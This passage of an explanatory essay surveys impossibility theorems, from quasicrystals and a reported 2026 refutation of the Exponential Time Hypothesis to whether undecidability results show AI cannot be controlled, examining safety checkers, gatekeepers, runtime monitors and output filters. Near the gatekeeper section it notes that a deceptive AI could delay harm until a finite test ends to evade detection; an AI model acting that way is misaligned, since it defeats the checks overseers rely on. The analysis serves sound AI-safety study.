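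Coleman and Mandula had also assumed, as everyone then did, that symmetry operations A and B combine through the difference AB − BA. In the early 1970s Yuri Golfand and Evgeny Likhtman in Moscow, and soon afterwards Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino, among others, wrote down supersymmetric theories, in which some operations combine through the sum AB + BA. These operations exchange particles with whole-number spin for particles with half-integer spin, such as electrons. Combining two of them this way produces a shift in space and time, so internal changes and spacetime were linked after all.

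The 1967 theorem remains correct for the symmetries it covers, but physicists gave up the broader lesson that no symmetry can relate particles with different spins. In 1975 Rudolf Haag, Jan Łopuszański and Martin Sohnius repeated the classification, allowing both ways of combining operations, and found that supersymmetry was essentially the only new possibility. As after Bohm's theory, a more careful impossibility result replaced the one people had applied too broadly.

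Experiments have yet to find any of the extra particles that supersymmetry predicts. The broader lesson still fails, because Coleman and Mandula's result concerned which theories are possible, and a consistent theory is enough to refute a claim of that kind. The weaker claim that nature contains no such symmetry still has no counterexample.

### Crystals with fivefold symmetry

For most of the twentieth century, crystallographers held that no crystal could have fivefold symmetry, which means looking the same after a fifth of a turn. Their proof concerned periodic crystals, which repeat one arrangement of atoms at regular steps in three directions. A rotation that leaves such a crystal looking the same must carry each step to a whole-number combination of steps, so the rotation's matrix, written with the steps as coordinate axes, contains only whole numbers. Its diagonal entries therefore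 add up to a whole number. For a rotation by an angle θ, that sum is 1 + 2 cos θ in any coordinates, so 2 cos θ must be a whole number. Besides a full turn, this allows only 60, 90, 120 and 180 degrees. A fifth of a turn, or 72 degrees, is ruled out because 2 cos 72° is about 0.618.

In April 1982 Dan Shechtman, a materials scientist at the US National Bureau of Standards, passed a beam of electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. The electrons formed a pattern of sharp spots with tenfold symmetry. Crystallographers believed that only periodic crystals produced sharp spots, but no periodic crystal can produce tenfold symmetry. Shechtman and three colleagues published the result in 1984.

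Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel prizes, reasonably objected that several ordinary crystals grown together at angles could imitate the pattern. By 1987 researchers had grown large enough samples of similar alloys to examine with X-rays, and these still showed the forbidden symmetry. Most crystallographers accepted the result, though Pauling never did.

They had been wrong to think that sharp spots require periodic order. In the 1970s the mathematician Roger Penrose had found tiles that cover a floor in an orderly pattern that never repeats, and in 1982 Alan Mackay showed that atoms arranged in this way would also produce sharp spots. Shechtman's alloy has a similar non-repeating order. Physicists named such materials quasicrystals, and the proof about periodic crystals doesn't cover them.

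In the early 1990s the International Union of Crystallography changed its definition of a crystal from a solid with a repeating structure to one that gives an essentially sharp diffraction pattern. The rule "No crystal has fivefold symmetry" holds only under the old definition. Crystallographers could have kept that definition and said Shechtman's alloy was not a crystal, but the rule would then have been less useful for predicting the diffraction patterns of ordered solids.

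### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

No one has ever proved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a group of switches can be set to satisfy every rule on a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. With n switches there are 2^n possible settings, which is about a thousand for ten switches and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for a few hundred. Researchers knew methods much faster than trying every setting, but the time these methods needed still grew exponentially.

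In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that 3-SAT can't be solved in less than exponential time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives its usual form, that for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables. A stronger version, SETH, covers k-SAT, where each clause has up to k variables, and holds that for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm runs in time 2^((1−ε)n). The main evidence for ETH was that capable people had looked for a faster algorithm and not found one, whereas the ban on perpetual motion has a well-tested theory behind it.

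OpenAI announced an AI-written refutation on 26 October 2026. It came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared with a second refutation, also formalised in Lean. An internal Claude model had found its core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both algorithms even count the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. Their running time is at most about

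2^(C·n·log log n / √log n)

for some constant C. Under ETH the exponent would have to stay above some fixed fraction of n. Here the fraction is C·log log n / √log n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually drops below any c that a defender of ETH might choose.

The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With C set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, it is 0.75 when n is 2⁶⁴ and still about 0.31 when n is 2¹⁰²⁴. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's method divides the switches into teams, counts within each team, and combines summaries of the results. Adding one switch to a team doubles the counting, but smaller teams need more summaries. The algorithm limits both the counting and the summaries by making each team a smaller fraction of the switches as the puzzle grows.

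Nobody will ever solve a real puzzle faster with these algorithms. According to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the puzzle's switches and rules). *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of Anthropic's type gain nothing below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, and the observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. ETH is still false, because it is a claim about how running time grows as puzzles become arbitrarily large.

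Checking the result went quickly. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (Xu Yue, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead the effort to understand and verify it, and that he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. Impagliazzo found the first version unreadable, so the team wrote a clearer one before publication. Others posted simpler proofs within days. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) notes that by late November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof.

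Researchers had used ETH to argue that many other problems are hard. One is finding k people in a network of n who all know one another. Trying every group takes roughly n^k steps, and if ETH were true, no algorithm could do much better. SETH likewise implied that nobody could find a perpendicular pair among n vectors much faster than by comparing every pair. The failure of ETH and SETH removes the argument for these conclusions, but Fortnow stresses that it doesn't make them false, and they may well be true.

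Some conclusions turned out to be false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Vertex Cover and Independent Set, two standard network problems, among those that have subexponential algorithms as a result of the refutation. It reports that no such algorithm is known for variants in which the chosen points must form a connected group. The natural way to turn those variants into 3-SAT needs about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n cancels the saving.

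In the case of Cluster Editing, an unproved hypothesis made a true conjecture look false. The task is to decide whether adding or removing at most k links can turn a network into separate groups whose members are all linked to one another. Yixin Cao and Jianer Chen conjectured that an algorithm could do this in time subexponential in k, but other researchers soon proved that such an algorithm would contradict ETH. Firbas and Sorge (2026) have now proved the conjecture in *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time*. The new 3-SAT algorithms were not enough, because describing the groups takes about k log k bits. Firbas and Sorge first had to prove that every network can be broken into sparser pieces with much shorter descriptions.

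Much of the rest can be rebuilt on a weaker hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. An equivalent form of it says that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any ε > 0. The new algorithms do not refute it, because their exponent is still larger than n^(1−ε) once n is large enough. Under this hypothesis, many of the old results hold with slightly weaker bounds. For a version of 3-SAT on flat networks, for example, ETH ruled out running times whose exponent grows more slowly than √n, while the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out exponents of n^(1/2−ε). But the Satisfiability Hypothesis is also unproven, and it is supported by the same kind of evidence that ETH once had, the failure to find a faster algorithm. The paper already discusses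 what to fall back on if it fails.

The larger question of P versus NP remains open. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time (time proportional to some fixed power of the input's length). ETH is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, so P ≠ NP can still be true even though ETH is false. The new running time is still far above any polynomial. Xu calls the refutation an important step towards settling P versus NP, but Fortnow's account gives little reason to think so. He notes that the algorithm brings nothing new for the Travelling Salesman problem, and that subexponential algorithms for every problem in NP would require a far faster method for 3-SAT.

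### Why the theorem can survive when its application falls

An impossibility theorem has the form "if A, then no X exists", and applying it to the world requires the bridging assumption that A is true. Finding a genuine X shows that A is false, so the theorem is still valid but doesn't apply. This happened with hidden variables, where A included additivity, with particle symmetries, where it included one way of combining operations, and with crystals, where it was periodic order.

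One example is enough to refute a conjecture that something doesn't exist. For instance, an algorithm that solved 3-SAT in subexponential time would refute the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Theorems of the form "if ETH is true, this problem is hard" would still be correct, but nobody could use them to show that the problem is hard. Some impossibility results about AI also rest on unproved assumptions about hard problems, and they could lose their support in the same way.

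Physicists call impossibility theorems no-go theorems. As with Duhem's experiments, a contradiction doesn't show which assumption is false, and Laudisa thinks physicists often choose one to reject too quickly. He discusses a theorem by Anthony Leggett that seemed to show that "realism" fails in quantum mechanics even if influences can travel instantly between distant particles. Leggett's version of realism requires particles to have definite properties that do not depend on measurement, and Laudisa replies that earlier proofs had already ruled out those properties. He therefore thinks physicists can learn little from the theorem about more plausible kinds of realism. He thinks they should say what they believe the world is made of before asking which theorems matter.

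Oldofredi (2019), in *No-Go Theorems and the Foundations of Quantum Physics*, partly agrees with Laudisa. He accepts the warning about dubious assumptions and uses it against a theorem that seems to exclude particles from quantum field theory. But he defends a result by Gisin that Laudisa had rejected, arguing that its assumptions are clear and its reasoning isn't circular. Laudisa's criticism seems best used as a reason to examine each theorem's assumptions, since it gives no general reason to distrust impossibility theorems.

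What a theorem rules out also depends on the question it is used to answer. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, argues that results like Bell's are constraints, which become no-go theorems only when someone adds a context and a view of what is plausible in it. He takes a quantum state of three separated particles whose measurement results no local theory can explain. An ordinary computer model can reproduce the results of a standard set of measurements on it if one party sends another a single bit. A hidden signal between distant particles is hard to believe, so the theorem counts against the model as a theory of nature. It doesn't count against a machine built to produce the same outputs, because an engineer can easily have one part send a bit to another.

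Sometimes people accept a theorem but dispute the bridging assumption that its formal statement means what it is usually taken to mean. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is usually taken to show that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, accepts the theorem but argues that it concerns one formula, which is stronger than the ordinary claim that no proof ends in a contradiction. He offers a proof of the ordinary claim using only the methods of arithmetic. He also compares the usual reading of Gödel to the overextension of von Neumann's argument, partly because von Neumann promoted both. Logicians who think Gödel's formula correctly expresses consistency can keep the usual reading.

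These four episodes don't show how often accepted impossibility claims fail, because in each of them the claim, or the common reading of it, did fail. Other accepted claims, such as Wantzel's theorem and the ban on perpetual motion, still stand. Estimating a failure rate would require a list of accepted claims drawn up before anyone knew which would fail, with theorems, physical laws and unproved conjectures counted separately.

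## Do undecidability theorems show that AI cannot be controlled?

Many proposed proofs that AI cannot be controlled build on a result from 1936, when Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Later authors replace "stop" with "harm people" and draw conclusions about superintelligence. Most of the mathematics is sound, so the dispute is about the assumptions that connect it to AI, which concern how people would build an AI and what they would require of a safety checker.

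### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that adds two numbers soon halts, whereas one that counts upwards from 1 until it reaches a negative number never does. The halting problem is to determine, for any program M and any input w, whether M halts when it runs on w. If M halts, anyone who waits long enough will see it stop, but if it is still running after a year, it may halt later or run forever.

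Suppose somebody wrote a perfect predictor D, which takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly answers "halts" or "runs forever". Programs are text, so a program can be given as input to another program or to itself. A programmer could then write a program G, which takes the text of any program and uses D to check whether that program would halt on its own text. G loops forever if D answers "halts" and stops if D answers "runs forever".

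Now the programmer runs G on its own text. If D predicts that G halts, G loops forever, and if D predicts that G runs forever, G halts. D is wrong either way, so there is no perfect predictor.

The argument shows that any given predictor fails on some program, but a different predictor may get that program right. For any single program and input, either a predictor that always answers "halts" or one that always answers "runs forever" is correct, although people may not know which. The term "undecidable" therefore applies to the whole infinite set of questions, not to any one of them.

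### From halting to harm

Computer scientists extend this result to other questions by reduction, which means showing that a method for answering the new question would also answer the old one. Suppose a laboratory had a perfect safety checker S. Given any program and input, S always finishes and correctly answers whether the program will ever take some forbidden action, such as opening a safe. Take any program M and input w, and write a new program P with two steps:

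1. Run M on w in a simulation that cannot affect anything outside.
2. If the simulated run stops, open the safe.

If M halts on w, P reaches the second step and opens the safe. If M runs forever, P never gets past the first step and the safe stays shut. P is therefore safe exactly when M does not halt on w. Without running P, the laboratory could give its text to S and learn from the answer whether M halts. This works for every M and w, so S would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist.

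In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this reduction to AI. Their version of P runs an arbitrary program and then calls a procedure named HarmHumans. They conclude that the "harming problem" is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can decide for every program R and input D whether running R on D will harm humans.

Alfonseca and colleagues use two definitions to apply this theorem to superintelligence. They define a superintelligent machine as one that takes the state of the world as input, acts on the world according to its program's output, and can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer able to run any program. They call such a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. They deduce that the containment problem is incomputable,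 meaning that "no single algorithm can find a solution for an arbitrary instance". This result rules out a general checking algorithm, whereas the paper's title claims that no design for a superintelligent machine can be contained.

The proof does not depend on the machine's intelligence. An ordinary laptop connected to a robot arm would count as a superintelligent machine if it had unlimited memory. The definition of containment is also very strict, because a containment strategy must allow everything harmless. Guards who blocked every action of an AI would prevent all harm but fail the definition, as would guards who allowed only a large and useful set of actions that they could check. Alfonseca and colleagues reasonably worry that the most secure confinement would make an AI useless, but their theorem does not show that useful confinement must allow harm.

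A single machine facing endlessly many situations is enough for undecidability, and a defender of the theorem might answer that a superintelligence is such a machine. In the proof, R can stay fixed while M and w arrive as input. But R is dangerous because somebody wrote it to harm people whenever the simulated program halts. Another machine could simulate any program it received and then print "finished", without ever calling HarmHumans. That machine is harmless on every input, even though nobody can always predict which simulations will finish. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program and is able to do harm. They would also need to show that its harmful acts depend on its computations in a way that no checker could follow.

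They consider the reply that engineers could restrict themselves to programs they know how to verify. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, already works for tasks like train scheduling. They reject this reply for superintelligence because such a machine would be written in a general-purpose programming language and would have to take in the state of the world to help with problems like epidemics or climate change. But people also write calculators in general-purpose languages. The essay *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* points out that reliable calculators exist even though no general algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary system will behave like one. The essay still places the burden of proof on AI researchers, since nothing guarantees that the system they build will be predictable. The theorem supports that much, because it means nobody can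 build whatever they like and rely on a checker to determine afterwards whether it is safe.

### Rice's theorem and its conditions

Safety is one of many properties that no program can check in general. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that every non-trivial property of programs' behaviour is undecidable. "Behaviour" here means the output a program gives for each input, if any, and a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

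The proof is another reduction. Suppose a program Q has a property that a program that never answers would lack, such as "answers every request". Given M and w, we can write a program that first runs M on w and, if that run stops, does whatever Q would do with the request. The new program has the property if M halts on w, because it then behaves exactly like Q, and lacks it if M runs forever, because it then never answers. Anyone who could check the property could therefore solve the halting problem. If the never-answering program has the property, as with "never opens the safe", Q is instead a program that lacks it, and the rest of the argument is the same.

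Alfonseca and colleagues state the theorem too broadly, as if it covered any non-trivial property of a machine. Whether a program's text is under a hundred lines long is a non-trivial property, but it is easy to check. Engineers can use checks on the text to get round the theorem, because a fact about a program's text can guarantee a fact about its behaviour. If a programming language has only one instruction that opens the safe, a program without that instruction cannot open it. A checker that looks for the instruction will reject some programs that contain it but never reach it, but will never pass a program that could open the safe.

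Applying these theorems to a real AI means assuming that a single checker must handle every program, that the programs have unlimited time and memory, that the checker must always give the right verdict and never abstain, and that safety is a well-defined property of behaviour. Dropping the last assumption would not help anyone control AI, because a laboratory cannot check for harm that it cannot define. Two papers from 2026 examine what happens when the other three change.

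### What a gatekeeper can certify

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides, from the text alone, whether each may run. The gatekeeper's rulebook is checkable, meaning that every program it covers has a finite certificate that a machine can verify in finite time. The three possible rules are that a program must never take a forbidden action, that its published output must not depend on a secret, or that it must eventually answer every request.

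His first theorem shows that these rules fail in different ways. For a forbidden action, the gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until it happens, but no checkable rulebook covers all the safe programs and no others. For secrecy and for answering, no checkable rulebook can cover exactly the compliant programs or exactly the violators, because two published reports that agree so far may differ later, and a report that has stopped looks the same as a slow one. A second theorem gives the general reason. Certificates can establish a kind of behaviour only if a finite record of events settles it, and no finite record can show that something will never happen.

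Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, provides an example. A short program could test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and open the safe if it found an exception. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. Mathematicians know of no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any practical test. A proof of the conjecture would serve as the program's certificate of safety.

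For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program q that the rulebook fails to certify. The program q searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified q, q would find the certificate and open the safe, so the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. The rulebook therefore never certifies q, q searches forever, and the safe stays shut. A rulebook whose verifier is n bits long fails to certify a safe program of about n bits. When Pérez-Acle built q for four simple rulebooks, each q was under a thousand characters longer than its rulebook.

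This failure makes the gatekeeper less useful without making it less safe. It refuses q, which would have done no harm, and it has still admitted nothing dangerous. Pérez-Acle works out exactly what such a gatekeeper can achieve. Let P now stand for the set of all permitted programs and O for those the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. It needs only a set A that it can check, with

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

and it does not matter which optional programs fall inside A. Gatekeepers of this kind are already in use. The eBPF verifier, for instance, admits an extension to an operating system's kernel only if it can prove the extension safe, and so turns away some safe ones.

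Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that even in the best case people must accept a small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. That is true if the checker has to classify every program as harmful or harmless. But if it can also answer "don't know", and a gatekeeper refuses every program not shown to be harmless, no harmful program need ever get through.

Pérez-Acle notes that his theorems cover the worst case and give no probability that a real AI agent will cause harm, and that the forbidden action is a specified event, "not a model of harm". He also measured how often a simple test fails on 2.2 million random programs, none of them written to defeat it. About 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. Running each program for 8 steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, while running it for 128 steps or more missed none. A deceptive AI could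 easily get a harmful program past such a test by delaying the harm until the test was over, so the result at 128 steps is little evidence that the test would work against one. A gatekeeper that demands a certificate does not have this weakness.

### Finite computers and limited time

Real computers have finite memory, which makes every question about their behaviour decidable in principle. A computer with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states. If it runs without outside input for more than 2^m steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same cycle forever, so a checker could answer the question by simulating it for that long. With only 100 bits this may take about 10³⁰ steps, and a laptop has tens of billions of bits.

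Pérez-Acle proves that if programs may run for at most T steps, a checker that is always right must spend about T steps on some of them, up to a constant factor. Suppose a checker always answered in far fewer. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text, opens the safe if the answer is "safe", and does nothing if the answer is "unsafe". The checker would be wrong in both cases. Pérez-Acle also tried eight checkers against programs written to defeat them, and only the one that simulated all T steps was right. Simulating every step may be acceptable for an hour-long job, since a laboratory can run the program for an hour in a sandbox, a sealed environment where it can do no damage, but it is useless for an AI meant to operate for years.

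*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, by Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita, combines the infinite and finite cases. Its main theorem is that no universal procedure can certify the safe behaviour of a "highly expressive AGI" infallibly, completely and tractably. An infallible procedure never certifies an unsafe system, a complete one certifies every safe system, and a tractable one runs in polynomial time. A procedure may still have any two of these properties in a given setting. For example, a conservative gatekeeper is incomplete because it fails to certify some safe systems.

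When a system can receive unlimited inputs, the theorem follows from Rice's. For a single finite system, Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable, but argues that checking it can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If P ≠ PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe and nobody has proved, no polynomial-time checker can handle every such case. He also mistakenly writes that P ≠ PSPACE rules out every sub-exponential checker, which would require a stronger assumption.

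### Building only what people can check

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), the preprint of their 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem but reply that it concerns arbitrary programs, which engineers can avoid by building only from parts with proven properties.

Their example is a feedforward neural network, which passes its input through a fixed number of layers of arithmetic and therefore always halts. They assume a judge function J, which takes an input i and an output o and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. If every input is L bits long, a checker could run the network on all 2^L possible inputs and apply J to each result, so whether the network always satisfies J is decidable. For L = 20, that takes about a million runs. A message of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, has L = 8,000 and would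 take about 10^2408 runs, so nobody could ever finish. Cleverer methods may avoid trying every input, but Agarwal (2026) notes in *No Certificate for Alignment* that the general problem is NP-hard even for feedforward networks.

Melo and colleagues avoid the enumeration by checking each output as it appears. When an input i arrives, the network M computes o = M(i), and then the judge computes J(i, o). If J returns "true", the system releases o. If J returns "false", the system releases a substitute for which J returns "true" on that input. Every output the system releases therefore satisfies J for any network that halts, even one trained to be harmful. This method takes one run of the judge per output, while the full check needed 2^L runs.

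The filter turns the original network into a different system whose outputs meet the judge's standard by construction. Rice's theorem still holds, because this does not determine whether the original network was aligned.

The guarantee covers only what the judge can check. Melo and colleagues describe a network that should report the probability that a picture shows a cat, but whose output can fall below 0 or above 1. Replacing anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0 ensures that the answer is a possible probability, but it doesn't correct an answer of 0.9 for a picture of a dog. To stop a superintelligence from doing harm, the judge would have to recognise a harmful plan, perhaps one that its designers could not understand. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge is the main difficulty.

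If the output is itself a computer program, the judge cannot approve exactly the safe programs, because it would then be the perfect checker S, which cannot exist. It would have to be conservative, as Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper is, and reject some safe programs. The system also needs an acceptable substitute for every input. "No answer" will do for a chatbot, but a self-driving car on a highway may have no action that its designers can be sure is safe.

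### Putting the model in a loop

A language model produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, which might never come, so developers impose a maximum length. An agent puts the model inside another loop, where the model's output leads to an action and the result becomes the next input. Melo and colleagues warn that this can remove the guarantee of stopping, because the outer loop may never end. A judge waiting for the final output would then never have anything to judge. The judge was also defined for only one output at a time. If it approves any payment under $1,000, for instance, an agent could empty an account with a few hundred approved payments.

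Their remedy is a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They suggest a limit closer to 2⁸⁰ steps than to 2^1,000,000, the number of states of a computer with a million bits of memory. They also suggest about 32 final states, few enough for specialists to inspect. Even 2⁸⁰ steps would take two weeks at a billion billion steps a second. They add that halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make the system aligned. Halting also limits the system's usefulness, and operators who restart a useful agent every morning bring back the open-ended loop that the counter was meant to remove.

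A judge that always finishes can check each action before the agent takes it, for as long as the agent runs, so a counter is not always necessary. If the judge keeps a running total, it can also stop the agent from emptying the account. Pérez-Acle lists such runtime monitors among the mechanisms his theorem does not cover, because they block a forbidden action when it comes up instead of predicting it. They can enforce a prohibition indefinitely if somebody can specify what is prohibited. They can't ensure that an agent eventually completes its task, and they can't prevent harm from a combination of actions nobody thought to prohibit.

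Gumbau Mezquita has a different objection to Melo and colleagues. He grants that they can check one finite system, but argues that an AGI which rewrites itself needs a guarantee covering every finite system it might become. He cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it is true in all finite structures. This again rules out a general method, but mathematicians routinely prove particular statements about all finite structures, and an engineer who has designed one system needs a proof of one statement.

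### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita also proves a theorem about self-modification. He treats a modification as a rule that turns each program into another, and considers safety properties that a program that never answers would lack. The theorem covers rules that leave that program unsafe, turn at least one safe program unsafe, and depend only on what a program does, not on how it is written. For any such rule, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the modification leaves its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status.

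He concludes from this that no algorithm can decide whether a system known to be safe now will be safe after its next modification, and that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. This conclusion does not follow from the theorem. In his illustration, "safe" means answering every input, and the modified program can answer at most the input 0. An algorithm given a program known to be safe can therefore always output "unsafe after modification" and be correct. The undecidable part in this example is whether the program was safe before the modification.

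The conclusion does hold for some other modifications. Suppose a program is harmless if it never opens the safe, and the modification makes every program open it after giving its first answer. A harmless program that never answers stays harmless, while one that answers becomes harmful. Telling the two apart would solve the halting problem.

Even here, the checker has to handle every program under a rule that is known to ruin some of them. Developers could instead permit only modifications that they have proved to preserve safety. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that limiting the permitted modifications can take a system outside the scope of his theorem, though it also removes some of the system's capacity for self-improvement. Developers could also put a filter like Melo and colleagues' where the system cannot alter it. Keeping a filter out of a superintelligence's reach might be extremely hard, but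 that is a security problem, and undecidability doesn't settle whether anyone could solve it.

The best practical objection to Melo and colleagues is that developers do not currently build AI from proved parts. They train large networks on data and study the result. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Lance Fortnow observes that Rice's theorem applies to programs in general, but that people knew how most well-designed programs worked, or at least how they were supposed to work. Nobody similarly understands how a neural network computes its answers, and people can mostly see only its inputs and outputs. This opacity is a strong reason to doubt that anyone can verify today's AI. But it comes from how developers build these systems, not from Rice's theorem, which would still hold if every AI were easy to understand.

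### The "proof" reported in October 2026

On 4 October 2026 a Ukrainian news site published a Russian-language article headlined *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически*, or "Impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI proved mathematically". The article credits a study in the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society*, without giving its authors, title or date. The only impossibility theorem the article describes is Rice's. The same journal published Rice's paper, *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, in 1953, and no 2026 paper is known to fit the description, so the study is probably Rice's paper.

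Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property. The article describes this fairly accurately but concludes from it that nobody can prove an AI will always behave safely, which is a no-guarantee claim. The headline makes the stronger claim that nobody can create a safe AI. Neither inference is valid, because Melo and colleagues' filter comes with a proof that every output satisfies its judge, and a system without such a proof may still be safe.

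The article's second barrier is lack of time, which it illustrates with the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a list of cities. By the article's figures, a computer would take 77 years to try every route through 20 cities. But computer scientists have known since 1962 how to solve a 20-city problem in roughly 400 million steps, which takes a modern computer seconds. Fortnow notes that good tools now often solve or closely approximate practical cases of such problems. The article's safety example, six parameters with ten settings each, has only a million combinations.

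A month earlier, the Ukrainian article *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence", 2026) had used the halting problem to argue that an all-powerful digital mind is impossible and that the "technological singularity", runaway growth in machine intelligence, is a myth. Turing's theorem does mean that no AI can solve the halting problem for every program. But a superintelligence only has to be far more capable than people, who have no general method either.

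## What do the other impossibility proofs about AI assume?

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than forty results that bear on AI, including Turing's and Rice's, and sorts them into five groups by what makes the task impossible.

- Deduction: nobody can prove or compute the answer in every case. Turing's, Rice's and Gödel's theorems belong here.
- Indistinguishability: different causes would produce the same observations. A spectator who sees a chess player lose cannot tell a poor player who wants to win from a strong player who wants to lose.
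- Induction: limited experience fits many theories. The "no free lunch" theorems prove that if every possible problem counts equally, all learning methods do equally well on average.
- Tradeoffs: no choice has every property people want. Theorems about voting are the best-known examples.
- Intractability: an answer exists, but finding it takes more time or memory than anyone has.

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the deductive results rule out a 100% guarantee of safety, although probabilistic guarantees remain attainable. They add that AI operates in a physical world whose axioms nobody knows, which supports the no-guarantee claim better than any of the theorems do. Melo and colleagues' filter comes with a proof despite Rice's theorem. But that proof describes a model of the computer and its surroundings, and the model may be wrong, as it may be in any proof about a physical system, such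 as a bridge.

Brcic and Yampolskiy also admit that some of the theorems are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions. For instance, counting every possible problem equally gives full weight to worlds in which the past is no guide to the future. Learning works in the actual world because that world has regularities. Several entries in the survey's table are not theorems. For example, Brcic and Yampolskiy mark as unproved the claim that an intelligent agent can be impossible to switch off.

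Brcic and Yampolskiy also acknowledge the limits of Yampolskiy's own proof that AI is uncontrollable. In the proof, a machine is given the order "Disobey!" It cannot carry out the order, because obeying would mean disobeying, so there is at least one order under which nobody controls the machine. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe this as a proof "under degenerate conditions". It covers only explicit control, or literal obedience, and they point out that it would equally prove that nobody can control another person, or even themselves. Army officers can command soldiers even though soldiers could not carry out that order either.

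### Checking every possible network

Deductive results leave open whether people could check a system that always halts. People can in principle check a feedforward network, but Agarwal proves that doing so is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can correctly decide for every such network whether it is safe on every input.

The link to 3-SAT, the puzzle about switches and rules, explains why. Many networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and output the total, or zero if the total is negative. Write 1 for a switch that is on and 0 for one that is off, and take the rule "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 3 is on". A single unit can compute

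max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

which is 1 if the switches break the rule and 0 if they satisfy it. With one such unit for each rule and a final unit that adds up their outputs, the network counts broken rules. Now call an output of zero harmful. The network is safe exactly when no setting of the switches satisfies every rule, so a fast and perfect checker of networks would also solve 3-SAT fast.

That argument concerns the worst case. A method could still be fast on every network anybody wants to use, and designers can choose networks that are easy to check. Suppose a network outputs a danger score and all its weights are zero or positive. Raising an input can then never lower the score, so running the network once with every input at its maximum gives the highest possible score. Such a network is less capable, however, because it cannot learn that opening a valve reduces the danger.

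Agarwal combines the hardness result with a theorem about checkers that only query a system and never read its weights. The resulting trilemma is that no checker can be sound (never pass a misaligned system), complete (pass every aligned one) and fast all at once, though any two are possible together. Existing tools give sound and complete answers for moderate-sized networks such as embedded controllers, but can take exponential time in the worst cases.

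Agarwal also offers an experiment as confirmation. A network with two inputs and 32 hidden units learned to keep its output at or above 0.5 across a square of inputs. A fast, sound method, which tracks the range of values each unit can take, certified this for up to 49% of the square. For the whole square, it could guarantee only that the output stayed above 0.0002. But 32 units of this kind divide the square into at most 529 pieces, and the network's output is a linear function on each piece. An exact checker would only need to check the corners of those pieces, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The experiment therefore shows how imprecise one method is, but it provides little evidence about what is possible.

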